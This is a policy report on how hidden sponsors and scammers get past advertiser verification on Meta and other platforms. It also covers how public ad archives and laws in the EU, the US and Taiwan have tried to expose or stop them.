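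The Progress 2028 ads appeared to support Harris but came from her opponents. Massoglia reported in *Pro-Trump dark money network tied to Elon Musk behind fake pro-Harris campaign* that Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit that backed Donald Trump, had registered "Progress 2028" as a fictitious name on 23 September and that the website followed three days later. A fictitious name here means a trading name, which is legal and routine to register. Progress 2028 was therefore a true name for the advertiser, and whoever managed the ads could have passed Meta's check with a genuine driving licence. Users still could not tell from the name which side had paid.

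Progress 2028 ran 646 ads on Meta that named a presidential candidate. They cost about $803,000 and were shown about 61 million times, according to the *Final 2024 Report* (2024), a study of election ads by Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship. Massoglia, writing for OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, used Virginia business filings and the website's domain records to connect the project to its sponsor. OpenSecrets published the findings on 16 October, 20 days before the election. The ads kept running, although visitors to the Facebook page began leaving comments calling it an effort by Elon Musk to mislead voters.

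The business filings identified the organisation but not the people who funded it. Shaw (2025) obtained the group's 2024 tax return for *Musk-Linked ‘Dark Money’ Group Got a $75 Million Anonymous Donation*. The group had raised $99.8 million, including $74.5 million from one person whose name federal law allowed it to withhold. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Musk sent tens of millions of dollars through the group in 2022, but Shaw could not identify the 2024 donor.

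Political action committees (PACs) must name their donors to the FEC, but sometimes they do so too late to inform voters. RBG PAC, named after the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opened its Facebook page on 8 October 2024. It spent about $1.1 million on Meta ads telling a mostly female audience that Trump did not support a federal abortion ban. A month after the election, news outlets reported on filings that showed Musk had funded it.

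Two linked pages, Future Coalition PAC and FC PAC, ran ads that presented Harris as a supporter of Israel in Michigan, which has a large Muslim population, and as a supporter of the Palestinians in Pennsylvania, which has a large Jewish population. Knowing the sponsor would have mattered to voters who saw these ads. Each PAC truthfully named itself as the payer. The Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship normally connects pages through shared phone numbers, email addresses and payers, but it found hardly any such links among the groups in this network, so it relied on press reports about where the money came from.

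### Owners and donors

Democratic groups have used fronts too. In 2018 the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal nonprofit, used fictitious names to sponsor five supposed local news outlets in three states, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *One super-PAC’s curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi–news site* (2024). Local government records in Washington, DC, linked the names to the fund.

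The article's main subject, the Main Street Sentinel, was harder to trace. It looked like a Michigan news site and published stories that favoured Democrats. Between February and November 2022 it spent about $1.4 million on Meta ads, which appeared at least 108 million times, almost always in Michigan. The ads reached their first million appearances within four days of its first post. Their label named "The Main Street Sentinel" as the payer, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, could not find that name in any state's business register. The website named its owner as Star Spangled Media LLC, a company formed in New York that February. The company's only listed officer was a registered agent, a firm that receives official mail for other companies.

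Reporters linked a Democratic strategist to the site but never identified its other backers. Columbia Journalism Review also found 69 citations of the Sentinel in leaflets from Forward Majority Action, a group that supports Democrats in state elections. The citations prove that the group found the site useful but don't prove that it paid for it, and the group did not respond to questions. The Sentinel was one of several partisan sites posing as newsrooms. Alba (2022) reported in *Meta is making millions off political ads from fake ‘pink slime’ newsrooms* that such sites had spent about $3.94 million on Meta's platforms by late October 2022.

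A record of beneficial owners would have shown an investigator who owned Star Spangled Media. It would have helped much less with Building America's Future, because a nonprofit has no owners. US banks have to identify only the person who controls a nonprofit, not the people who fund it. Finding a sponsor who hides behind a donation therefore requires a donor disclosure law.

The United States now collects less information about company owners than it planned to. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Neither the public nor advertising platforms would have had access to the register, and tax-exempt nonprofits did not have to report. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there.

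Banks still have to ask business customers who owns them. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal of 17 November 2026 to make FinCEN's February relief for repeat accounts permanent, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. The firm sees little value in collecting the same facts repeatedly. The 2025 exemption matters more because it leaves many owners' names only in banks' files, where platforms cannot look them up. A platform that wants to know who owns an advertiser has to ask, and none of the five forms of evidence that Facebook accepted from 2019 included the owners' names.

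### The campaign for Ilan Shor

Ilan Shor is a Moldovan politician convicted in 2017 over a fraud that drained more than $1 billion from the country's banks. In October 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned him for working with Russia to interfere in Moldovan politics. US companies may not do business with people under these sanctions, but Facebook sold another €14,000 of ads to Shor's official page over the following weeks. The Associated Press reported on the ads in February 2023 (Klepper and McGrath, 2023, *Facebook ran ads for a Kremlin-connected Moldovan oligarch sanctioned by the US*). By then, the campaign had moved to anonymous pages.

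Atanasova and Rusu (2024), in *Profiting from Propaganda*, tracked those pages for Reset.Tech, a group that investigates online platforms, and the Moldovan think tank WatchDog.md. Between October 2022 and March 2024 they found more than 800 ads on over 150 pages, with 175 million impressions in a country of about 2.5 million people. Meta publishes spending only in ranges, so the total can only be placed between €190,000 and €300,000. The higher figure is almost a quarter of what all political advertisers had spent on Facebook in Moldova since August 2020. Even at the higher figure, a thousand impressions cost less than €2, compared with about $13 for Progress 2028.

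The pages took names such as "Moldova 24/7" and "Central News Moldova" and gave google.com as their website. Building America's Future had passed its checks honestly, but Atanasova and Rusu found no sign that Meta had verified the identity of anyone running these pages. Some began political advertising within a day of taking their new names. The campaign is good evidence that Moldova still lacked this protection five years after Meta introduced it in the United States in 2018. We can learn little from it about whether a sponsor can defeat an identity check.

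The pages hid who was paying, but the ads were obviously meant to help Shor and his allies. Almost all of them named Shor or candidates connected to his parties, about 40% showed him speaking, and most carried Meta's political label. Searching labelled ads for the names of people under US sanctions would have found most of the campaign. Someone would still have had to separate ads for Shor from ads against him, but this was manageable because Moldova had only about 1,000 political ads a month on Facebook.

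Meta removed pages, but the operators set up new ones after each suspension, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook campaign promoted pro-Russian Shor Party messaging in Moldova* (2023). By December 2023, Meta had removed only 14 pages as a direct result of their political ads. It took down most of the others after *WIRED* asked for comment in January 2024, but 30 were still active in March. WatchDog.md (2025) dates the surge in anonymous pages to the end of 2022. Almost three years later, the security company Recorded Future (2025) was still noting reports of covert Facebook pages linked to Shor's organisation Evrazia.

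### Agencies and their clients

Many honest businesses buy ads through an agency, so the platform may know the agency well but nothing about its client. Horwitz and Tham examined how this works at Meta in articles from December 2025, which the Pulitzer board reproduces in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them to foreigners. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large Chinese agencies, which earn a commission of about 10%. These agencies let smaller ones use their accounts, and the smaller agencies find the advertisers. Meta has a contract with the large agency, which is a real company, but may never learn the advertiser's name. Meta calculated that about 19% of its 2024 revenue from China, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according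 to internal documents that Reuters obtained.

Horwitz tested the system by buying ads. He told three small agencies, in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, his real name and that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules. All three agreed, and each set up an account for him within hours of payment. Each charged a fee of $30 or less plus a share of his spending, payable in cryptocurrency. His ads suggested a return of 10% a week (more than 14,000% a year, compounded) and reached over 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people enquired, and he told them the return was too good to be true.

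Meta also protected the large agencies' accounts from automatic ad takedowns. Its software often takes down ordinary advertisers' ads as soon as it flags them, as Horwitz confirmed in an early test. An ad from a protected agency account stayed up until a member of staff had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In effect, Meta extended its trust in the agencies to clients it did not know. In May 2025, Meta's staff looked at 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month, and more than three quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. Meta said these numbers were not final.

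Company records could have helped Meta in at least one case. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, although more than half of its ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Reuters went to its registered address and found that it did not exist. Chinese business records also showed that its majority owner controlled several other companies that advertised on Meta's platforms. A bank that asked about beneficial owners would have had a reason to review these companies together. Meta told Reuters that it had since cut ties with Beijing Tengze.

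Meta replied that over 18 months its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. It had dropped some agencies for misconduct and reduced the commission of those that brought in too many bad ads. Its rules forbid the Chinese agencies from working with agencies or advertisers outside China. Meta promised to investigate the cases Reuters had found, and it deleted its public directory of approved partners, which had listed two of the three agencies that Horwitz used.

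Meta has shown that it can reduce the abuse. A team dedicated to China cut the share of revenue from banned ads to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

The Reuters articles give no sign that a covert political sponsor bought ads this way. In countries where Meta enforces its political rules, a rented agency account would probably help such a sponsor only with ads not declared as political, because the person running a declared ad must still show an ID. Google requires agencies to verify as their clients, which puts the client's name on record for election ads. But consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business warned that advertisers there use AI to produce false documents. An AI developer is in much the same position as Meta when its customers run relay services,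 which resell access to AI models through accounts they control.

### Accounts that changed hands

In December 2023 the Facebook page of Adam Klotz, a meteorologist at Fox News, began running ads in which an imitation of Donald Trump's voice promised $6,400 to anyone who filled in a form. Meta had correctly verified the page as Klotz's, but somebody had since taken it over and locked him out. The page had run more than 300 of these ads when ProPublica contacted Klotz in late August 2024, and he had not known about them. Fox News then asked Meta to remove the ads and give him back his page, but the ads kept running until early October.

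The page belonged to the largest of eight deceptive networks that ProPublica and the Tow Center exposed that month. Over several years, these networks had controlled more than 340 pages and placed over 160,000 ads about elections and social issues, which Meta showed nearly 900 million times. They had spent just over $25 million, which together made them the 11th-largest buyer of such ads in the United States since Meta began publishing the data in 2018.

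These totals cover much more than hijacked pages. The networks had created most of the pages, and the investigation did not report how much of the spending went through stolen ones. Most of the networks belonged to companies that collect and sell personal information. The ads were meant to make money, though some were political in tone, including more than 13,000 that used divisive rhetoric or false claims to promote unofficial Trump merchandise.

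The reporters found the networks by searching Meta's ad archive for words such as "stimulus" and "burial" and comparing the contact details on the labels. Klotz's page listed its payer as "Klotz Policy Group". The reporters couldn't find that name in any of the business registers they checked, but the web address on the label led them to other pages. Shared phone numbers and three web domains on the same server connected 232 pages in all. Meta could have made the same comparison, and it also has payment details and records of the devices people use to log in.

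Meta had acted against about 140 of the pages before the reporters contacted it. It said that its systems had already disabled a large portion of them and that it had reviewed and acted on the rest. Four of the networks still ran more than 5,000 ads in October, and the largest started using an average of two pages a day in the first half of the month. Jeff Allen, a former Meta data scientist, told ProPublica that enforcement is harder because a single page can be connected to several ad accounts and user profiles. Unless Meta also finds the connected accounts, the people behind a page can use them again.

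Some advertisers use other people's identities, with or without their knowledge. One former insurance broker told ProPublica that her boyfriend at the time had registered a company in her name without permission and used her "as another person to hide behind". He did not respond to ProPublica's questions. The company was one of four that together spent $2.1 million on more than 21,000 ads. During the Reuters test, someone using the Vietnamese agency's WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake US-based accounts. That price, if typical, would not deter a network that spends millions, though it would deter a prankster.

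Checking identity again when a page changes hands would catch many thefts. Some of these changes are easy to see. Atanasova and Rusu found a page that once belonged to a pastry shop in Barcelona, whose owner had lost control of her profile by 2017. In July 2023 the page began running ads about Moldova, with the old posts about cakes still on display. Honest sales and handovers would trigger the check too. A second check does little about rented accounts, because the real owner can pass it. To find rented accounts, a platform has to look at who pays for the ads and whether the new ads make sense for the account's owner.

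### Pages made in bulk

More than 60% of the pages in the Shor campaign came from a much larger stock created months earlier. Reset.Tech's *Under the Radar* (2023) had already found a similar stock while looking into pro-Russian ads in Germany and France. About 90 pages with oddly similar names, such as "Delightful er3" and "Nice mg3", had paid for 306 of these ads. A search for the same pattern found more than 242,000 pages. Only 750 of them had ever advertised, and 70,000 had never posted anything.

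The German and French ads cost between $3,200 and about $32,000 in total and received at least 2.4 million impressions. Other pages from the same stock advertised scams in at least 32 countries, which suggests the operator worked for paying customers. The researchers could not identify the operator.

Meta removes millions of fake accounts every quarter, often within minutes, but it dealt with this network piece by piece. By September 2022 it had identified 703 pages active in the pro-Russian campaign. The network already had more than 40,000 pages by Reset.Tech's count, so removing all 703 would have eliminated less than 2% of them. The network then grew sixfold in nine months. A reviewer who looked at one page or one ad at a time could not see that the pages belonged together.

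The size of the stock behind the Shor pages is less certain. Atanasova and Rusu estimated up to 340,000 pages by multiplying 16,200 possible names by 21, the median number of pages per name. They had found only 346 of those names in use, so the estimate assumes that the operator also used the thousands of others. Even the 21,700 pages they obtained details for are a large number for Meta to have missed for most of a year. Pages from this stock also ran scam ads and ads for the pro-Russian operation Doppelganger.

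*Under the Radar* recommended using software to find repeated names and posts, and verifying accounts that run ads more strictly. Searching for names works well when they are as strange as "Delightful er3". But the study's second search, for an adjective followed by a noun, returned more than 344,000 pages, and a manual check of 400 names suggested that 1.25% were false matches. Deleting every match would therefore remove about 4,300 genuine pages. Verifying people before their first ad affects far fewer accounts, because only 750 of the 242,000 pages had advertised. The platform would also have to track every page a verified person uses, or someone could use one genuine ID to advertise from hundreds of pages.

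### A countermeasure for each route

The Shor campaign hid who was paying and used both stolen pages and pages made in bulk, so closing one of these routes would have slowed it but probably not stopped it.

| Route | Check it defeats | Countermeasure that would reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front | Identity of the account holder and registration of the payer's name | Ask who owns the company or funds the group, and compare the names with sanctions lists |
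| Reseller | Verification of the agency | Verify each client, and penalise agencies for their clients' ads |
| Hijacked or rented account | Identity check made once, at the start | Check again when control of the account changes; for rented accounts, examine the source of payment and changes in the ads |
| Throwaway pages | Review and removal of single ads and pages | Verify a person before the first ad, track all of that person's pages, and remove linked pages together |

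## What public ad archives revealed and missed

Journalists and researchers outside Meta relied on its public ad archive to expose the Shor pages and the scam networks of 2024. An archive can help people outside a company find what its own checks missed. Advertisers who know that rivals and reporters can look up their ads may also behave better, or not advertise at all.

Deterrence is hard to measure because archives don't show the ads that people decided not to run. The limited evidence suggests that archives do little to deter fraud. The networks found by ProPublica and the Tow Center advertised for years, even though anyone could have looked up their ads in the archive. Campaign managers with reputations to protect have more to fear, but sponsors who want to stay hidden can choose not to declare their ads.

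### What an entry contains

Facebook's original US archive recorded each political ad's text, image or video, along with the page that ran it, the payer named on the label and the dates. It gave spending and views only in ranges, such as $0 to $100 or 1,000 to 5,000 views, which makes totals very imprecise. In *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, Edelson, Sakhuja and colleagues (2019) studied 1.3 million ads from the Facebook, Google and Twitter archives and could only place total views between 8.67 billion and 33.8 billion.

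Anyone could search the archive on its website, and researchers approved by Facebook could query it through an API. Facebook also published a daily report that listed every page with political ads and gave the exact spending of those that spent more than $100. The website showed non-political ads only while they were running.

Facebook's archive listed 126,000 pages. The other two archives held much less. Google's left out issue ads, and Twitter's listed only a few hundred advertisers, according to NYU's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*.

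### The first security audit

In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy examined the US archive from May 2018 to June 2019. The API allowed searches only by keyword or page, so each week they took the list of pages from Facebook's spending report and requested every ad from each page. They collected 3.7 million ads, on which advertisers had spent about $625 million.

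More than half of the pages (54.6%) declared none of their political ads, so they never named a payer. Most of these pages were small, and together they accounted for 2.4% of the spending. These pages and others that named a payer on only some of their ads ran about 357,000 ads without a label, nearly 10% of the total, at a cost of at least $37 million. Edelson and colleagues thought many of these advertisers had misunderstood the rules.

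Three reviewers also assessed a random sample of 330 labels that contained text. They judged that 77% followed Facebook's policy and another 20% departed from it only by including extra information, such as an address. The remaining 3% obscured the payer with an acronym or named nobody, such as "the admins". The reviewers assessed only the form of the labels, because the researchers could not check whether a well-formed label was true.

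### Pages that acted together

A sponsor who runs the same ad from many pages leaves a pattern that is easier to spot than a single misleading label. The researchers adapted methods used against spam. Their software compared the text of ads and grouped pages that had run identical or very similar ones without disclosing a connection. The researchers then read the ads, page names and linked websites in each group to work out what the pages were doing.

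| Type of group | Groups | Spending | Example or description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political campaigns | 70 | $19.4 million | A candidate and a state party |
| Nonprofits | 35 | $8.3 million | 46 local pages of AARP, an association for older Americans |
| Dubious commerce | 23 | $13.6 million | "TrumpCare" health plans |
| Corporate campaigns | 19 | $371,000 | Groups that hid a company's backing |
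| Ordinary business | 18 | $6.2 million | A film's page and its production company |
| Inauthentic communities | 16 | $3.8 million | Pages posing as separate local or identity groups |
| Clickbait | 5 | $60,000 | A Lithuanian entertainment company |

The paper reports 172 groups, but these rows add up to 186, so some groups may appear under more than one type. About two thirds of the groups look harmless. For instance, AARP's branches had each named the local page as the payer, which was probably an honest mistake. The software could find coordination, but a person had to read the ads to tell charities from deceptive advertisers.

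The 16 inauthentic communities are the closest match to the Internet Research Agency's methods. One had 23 pages with names like "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". They posted mostly apolitical material at first and later added liberal political content, often on several pages at once. Each page's ads listed that page as the payer. The ads cost $163,539, more than the agency had spent on its own ads. People in Iowa saw them about six times as often, per head, as Americans overall. The researchers could not identify the sponsor, and they called such groups "likely" inauthentic because the archive held too little data to prove it.

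The three academics also warned that a determined advertiser could evade the method. Even so, they had used public data to find groups of pages that Facebook had apparently not connected. They told Facebook before they published, and it made internal changes that fixed some of the problems, according to Democracy Fund's *How political ad transparency can help fix democracy’s cybersecurity problem*.

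### Ads that vanished from the archive

Facebook had promised to keep political ads for seven years. But 7,817 ads that the researchers had downloaded later disappeared from the archive, and the researchers could not retrieve another 16,160 that Facebook had counted in its own report. Software faults caused some of the losses. Others occurred when Facebook applied new policies, such as an exemption for news publishers, to old ads, and in some cases the advertiser had probably disputed that its ad was political. When one of the researchers reviewed 300 of the removed ads, 79% did not seem to belong in the archive. The rest included ads from candidates for office, which clearly belonged there.

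After the researchers complained, Facebook restored 46,210 ads worth at least $7.4 million that it had accidentally excluded. The researchers could hardly have known that anything was missing without keeping their own copies and comparing them with Facebook's totals.

A larger failure came on 10 December 2019, two days before a British general election. About 40% of British political ads disappeared from Facebook's public archive, according to BuzzFeed. Reuters' *Thousands of UK political ads went missing from Facebook archive searches* (2019) listed the Conservative Party and the Brexit Party among the advertisers affected and credited Sky News with the first report. Facebook had not announced the fault, and Edelson and colleagues noted that researchers had to discover it themselves.

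Facebook then confirmed the outage and restored the British ads. KVIA's *Facebook promised transparency on political ads* reports that Facebook said several countries were affected, but could not say how many ads had gone missing and gave no cause. For part of the last week of the campaign, nobody outside Facebook could see who was spending what. The outage seems to have been an accident, but people who rely on an archive cannot easily tell whether ads were removed deliberately.

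### The European archive duty

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, turned the archive from a voluntary measure into a legal duty. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, as Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains. Under Article 39, these companies must publish the following details for every ad they show, political or not:

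- the ad's content, including the product, brand or subject;
- the person or organisation on whose behalf it runs, and whoever paid for it, if different;
- the dates on which it ran;
- the main criteria for targeting it, including any groups the advertiser excluded;
- the number of people it reached.

The company must keep each entry until a year after the ad last ran, and must provide an API and a tool that can search by several criteria at once. Meta's political archive keeps ads for longer and shows spending, neither of which Article 39 requires. The large advantage of the European duty is that an ad enters the archive whether or not anybody has recognised it as political.

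Amazon, Pornhub and XVideos each went to court to delay publishing their advertisers' details. Only Amazon won a delay, and the EU's Court of Justice overturned it. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, added ChatGPT to its list of those services as a search engine, so any ads shown there will need an archive too.

### X's archive

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €35 million for its ad archive, according to Agence Europe. A US congressional committee released the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. The European Commission (2026) describes an archive that was nearly useless for finding anything new. Users had to choose one advertiser, one country and a period, and could not search by an ad's content or payer, so researchers had to know which advertiser they suspected before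 they could search.

Each search took three minutes and 20 seconds, however little it returned. The Commission's technicians found that the page sent X's computers 100 requests, two seconds apart, to check whether the report was ready, and released it only after the hundredth. When they sent the 100 requests quickly, the same report arrived within seconds. At the normal speed, checking a single advertiser in all 27 member states would take 90 minutes.

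Many ads were also missing. A French research institute, ISC-PIF, drew a random sample of 250 ads that 151 users in France had seen over several months, and found only 58% of them in the archive, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The ads were missing mainly because X's archive dropped those from suspended or deleted accounts, the ones an investigator is most likely to care about. An earlier test by the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst had produced a better result for accuracy, but it covered ten ads that one user had seen the day before. The Commission suggested that the ads' recency might explain the difference, because entries seemed to go missing over time.

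X replied that the Commission had never explained what "searchable" meant, and that advertiser, country and date were already several criteria. The law's wording leaves some room for that argument. X also claimed that it had cut the waiting time as far as technical constraints allowed. That claim is much weaker, given how the delay worked and that X had told the Commission the time did not depend on the size of the search. X also said that independent auditors had found its archive compliant. If so, the auditors had passed a tool whose faults were obvious to researchers who tried to use it.

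In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the search tool, shorten the wait, publish more about each ad and open an API. X has six months to carry it out, and an external audit will follow. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements. Elon Musk, X's owner, is trying to overturn the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case.

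### TikTok and Meta

In May 2025 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's ad archive broke the law (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily findings*). TikTok then offered binding commitments, which the Commission accepted in December. TikTok promised to show each ad in full as users saw it, including the web addresses it linked to, and to update the archive faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). The commitments last five years, and TikTok paid no fine.

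The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta of 3 December 2026 concern its duty to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads, not its duty to keep an ad archive. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads with billions of views, and says that Meta had failed to adapt its measures to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk. Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, and it can still contest the findings before a final decision.

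Meta's archive was good enough for outsiders to find some of the company's failures. In its decision on X, the European Commission cited AI Forensics' discovery of pro-Russian ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2024, and pointed out that nobody could have made the same discovery with X's archive. If regulators and reporters look only at what archives reveal, the platform with the more useful archive will seem to have the bigger problem.

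### Undeclared ads and known exposures

Cybersecurity for Democracy pointed out that in the United States, an undeclared political ad that Facebook fails to detect disappears from the archive once it stops running. Le Pochat and colleagues could count the missed ads only because they had copied them while they were live. An archive of declared and detected ads is therefore least complete for sponsors who don't declare their ads, the group it most needs to expose.

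The European archives largely remove this problem. The researchers in Cyprus, for example, could find banned political ads by searching for candidates' names. Searching all ads still requires a good guess about what to look for, and an ad that names no candidate is easy to miss among commercial ads. The one-year limit also means investigators have to start fairly soon.

Archive data contributed very different things to the main exposures of advertising abuse.

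| Case | What archive data supplied | What else investigators used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian ads of 2016 | Nothing, as no archive existed | Facebook's internal investigation |
| Payer labels naming 100 senators, 2018 | Nothing, as no ads ran | Test applications |
| Main Street Sentinel, 2022 | Spending and reach | Business registers, which did not reveal the backers |
| Shor campaign in Moldova | Ads, reach and a range for spending | Page names and histories |
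| Network of 242,000 pages, 2023 | Ads that revealed a naming pattern | A search for pages, most of which had never advertised |
| Progress 2028 | Number of ads, spending and reach | Business filings and domain records, which identified the sponsor |
| Scam networks, 2024 | The ads themselves, and contact details that linked pages | Web domains and business registers |
| 63 scam advertisers, 2025 | Advertisers ranked by spending, and their ads | Complaints and fact-checks |
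| Meta's Chinese agencies, 2025 | No reported role | Internal documents and test purchases |
| Banned political ads in Cyprus, 2026 | The ads themselves | A list of candidates |

Investigators found the scam networks, the 63 scam advertisers and the Cypriot ads by searching ad archives or the archives' spending lists, and would have had great difficulty finding them otherwise. For Progress 2028 and the Main Street Sentinel, the archive mainly showed how large each campaign was, because an entry identifies the payer only by the name the platform accepted.

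An archive also covers only its own platform. The Campaign Legal Center (2020), a US group that works on election law, used Facebook's archive to identify ads from several groups that did not disclose their donors. One of them, Big Tent Project, ran ads against the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders under the page name "United We Succeed". The centre could not find out how much such groups had spent on similar ads on platforms without an archive.

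## Platform incentives and laws that required verification

Rob Leathern, who oversaw Facebook's check on political advertisers, told Reuters (2025) that he had expected the company to verify other advertisers next. It mostly didn't. In 2024 verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's advertising revenue. Most other advertisers needed only a user account, which requires a name, a birth date and an email address or phone number. Anyone Meta banned could sign up again. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Internal documents obtained by Reuters suggest that Meta held back mainly for financial reasons.

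### Revenue from scam ads

In a November 2025 article republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Horwitz reported that Meta's staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. They estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. In early 2026 Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London advertising conference that real scams "might" have accounted for 3-4% of revenue. That is between $5 billion and $7 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). This estimate is close to the lower figure in Meta's own documents.

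Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. An advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraud could stay but paid more for its ads. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine in ten advertisers with that rating would be fraudsters and one would be an honest business, which is a reason for some caution. Stone said that tests of the higher prices had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Big spenders had more leeway, and some could collect over 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

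Meta also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million in the first half of 2025. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that its staff thought carried a higher legal risk, so keeping to the limit would have let the team remove less than 4% of that income. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, which would have cost Meta much less than giving up the ads.

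### The cost of checking everyone

Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion, and that the company could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who did not verify. That would be up to $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, so the lost sales could have been much larger than the cost of the checks. Part of that revenue would have come from scammers, and part presumably from honest businesses unwilling to do the paperwork.

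A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long.

Meta's staff wrote that know-your-customer policies are "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", and believed that the company could introduce universal checks in any country in less than six weeks. They planned to announce, in the first half of 2025, a goal of verifying all advertisers. The announcement slipped to the second half of the year, and then Meta's leadership cancelled it for reasons that Reuters could not establish.

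Meta adopted a "reactive only" policy of accepting universal verification where lawmakers insisted on it. Its internal playbook advised staff to offer a voluntary scheme about a year before they expected regulation, ask for time for it to work, and extend it to "new and risky" advertisers after six months. If the regulator still required checks on everyone, staff were to ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta tries to stall regulators and said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools with more impact.

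### Searches in Japan

In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers. Its staff realised that Japanese officials were judging the company by searching its public ad archive for scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used in these searches, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wanted to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

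Meta then built keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the archive so that searches showed only active ads by default and its software rechecked any ad that appeared in a search.

Stone replied that Meta had removed these ads from its platforms as well as from the archive, and that fewer scam ads in the archive means fewer on the platforms. He is right that deleting an ad prevents further harm from it. But if Meta removes only the scam ads that regulators' searches would find, those searches are no longer a fair sample, and regulators will underestimate how many scam ads remain on the platforms. Researchers who use ad archives to measure abuse have the same problem.

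The clean-up left some ads for unlicensed casinos in Meta's archive, where Britain's Gambling Commission had been finding them. In January 2026 an official at the commission called the archive "a window into criminality" and said that Meta could find the ads too if it chose to look, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Overlooks Illegal Online Gambling Ads, Says UK Watchdog* (2026).

### Regulators and courts in 2026

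Verified advertisers' share of Meta's ad revenue rose to 70% in 2025. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a target of 90% by the end of 2026. When asked why it was not aiming for 100%, Meta said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Most of the remaining advertisers may be low-risk, but a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, and unverified advertisers could make up much more than a tenth of all advertisers because they tend to be small.

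In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, after Santa Clara County, California, filed a similar suit. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the state Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta knew about the fraud and profited from it while telling the public that it worked hard to prevent it.

It is unclear whether American courts will hold Meta responsible for scam ads. The company argued in another case that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). In a third suit, two financial professionals are suing because scammers impersonated them in ads. A federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissing that suit "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears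 Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In February 2026, two senators introduced a bill that would require "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers.

European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms took down 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. The groups complained to the European Commission, which had already sent Meta a formal request for information about scam ads, as Reuters reported.

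### Taiwan's law

Taiwan went further than any of these. In 2023, it ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators, who in 2024 demanded verification of all advertisers.

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, sets out the main duties. A platform must:

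- verify both the advertiser and whoever funds the ad, and name them on it, a duty in force since 1 January 2025;
- remove a suspected scam ad within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities, and suspend the advertiser's account;
- publish a yearly report on the ads it removed and the accounts it suspended.

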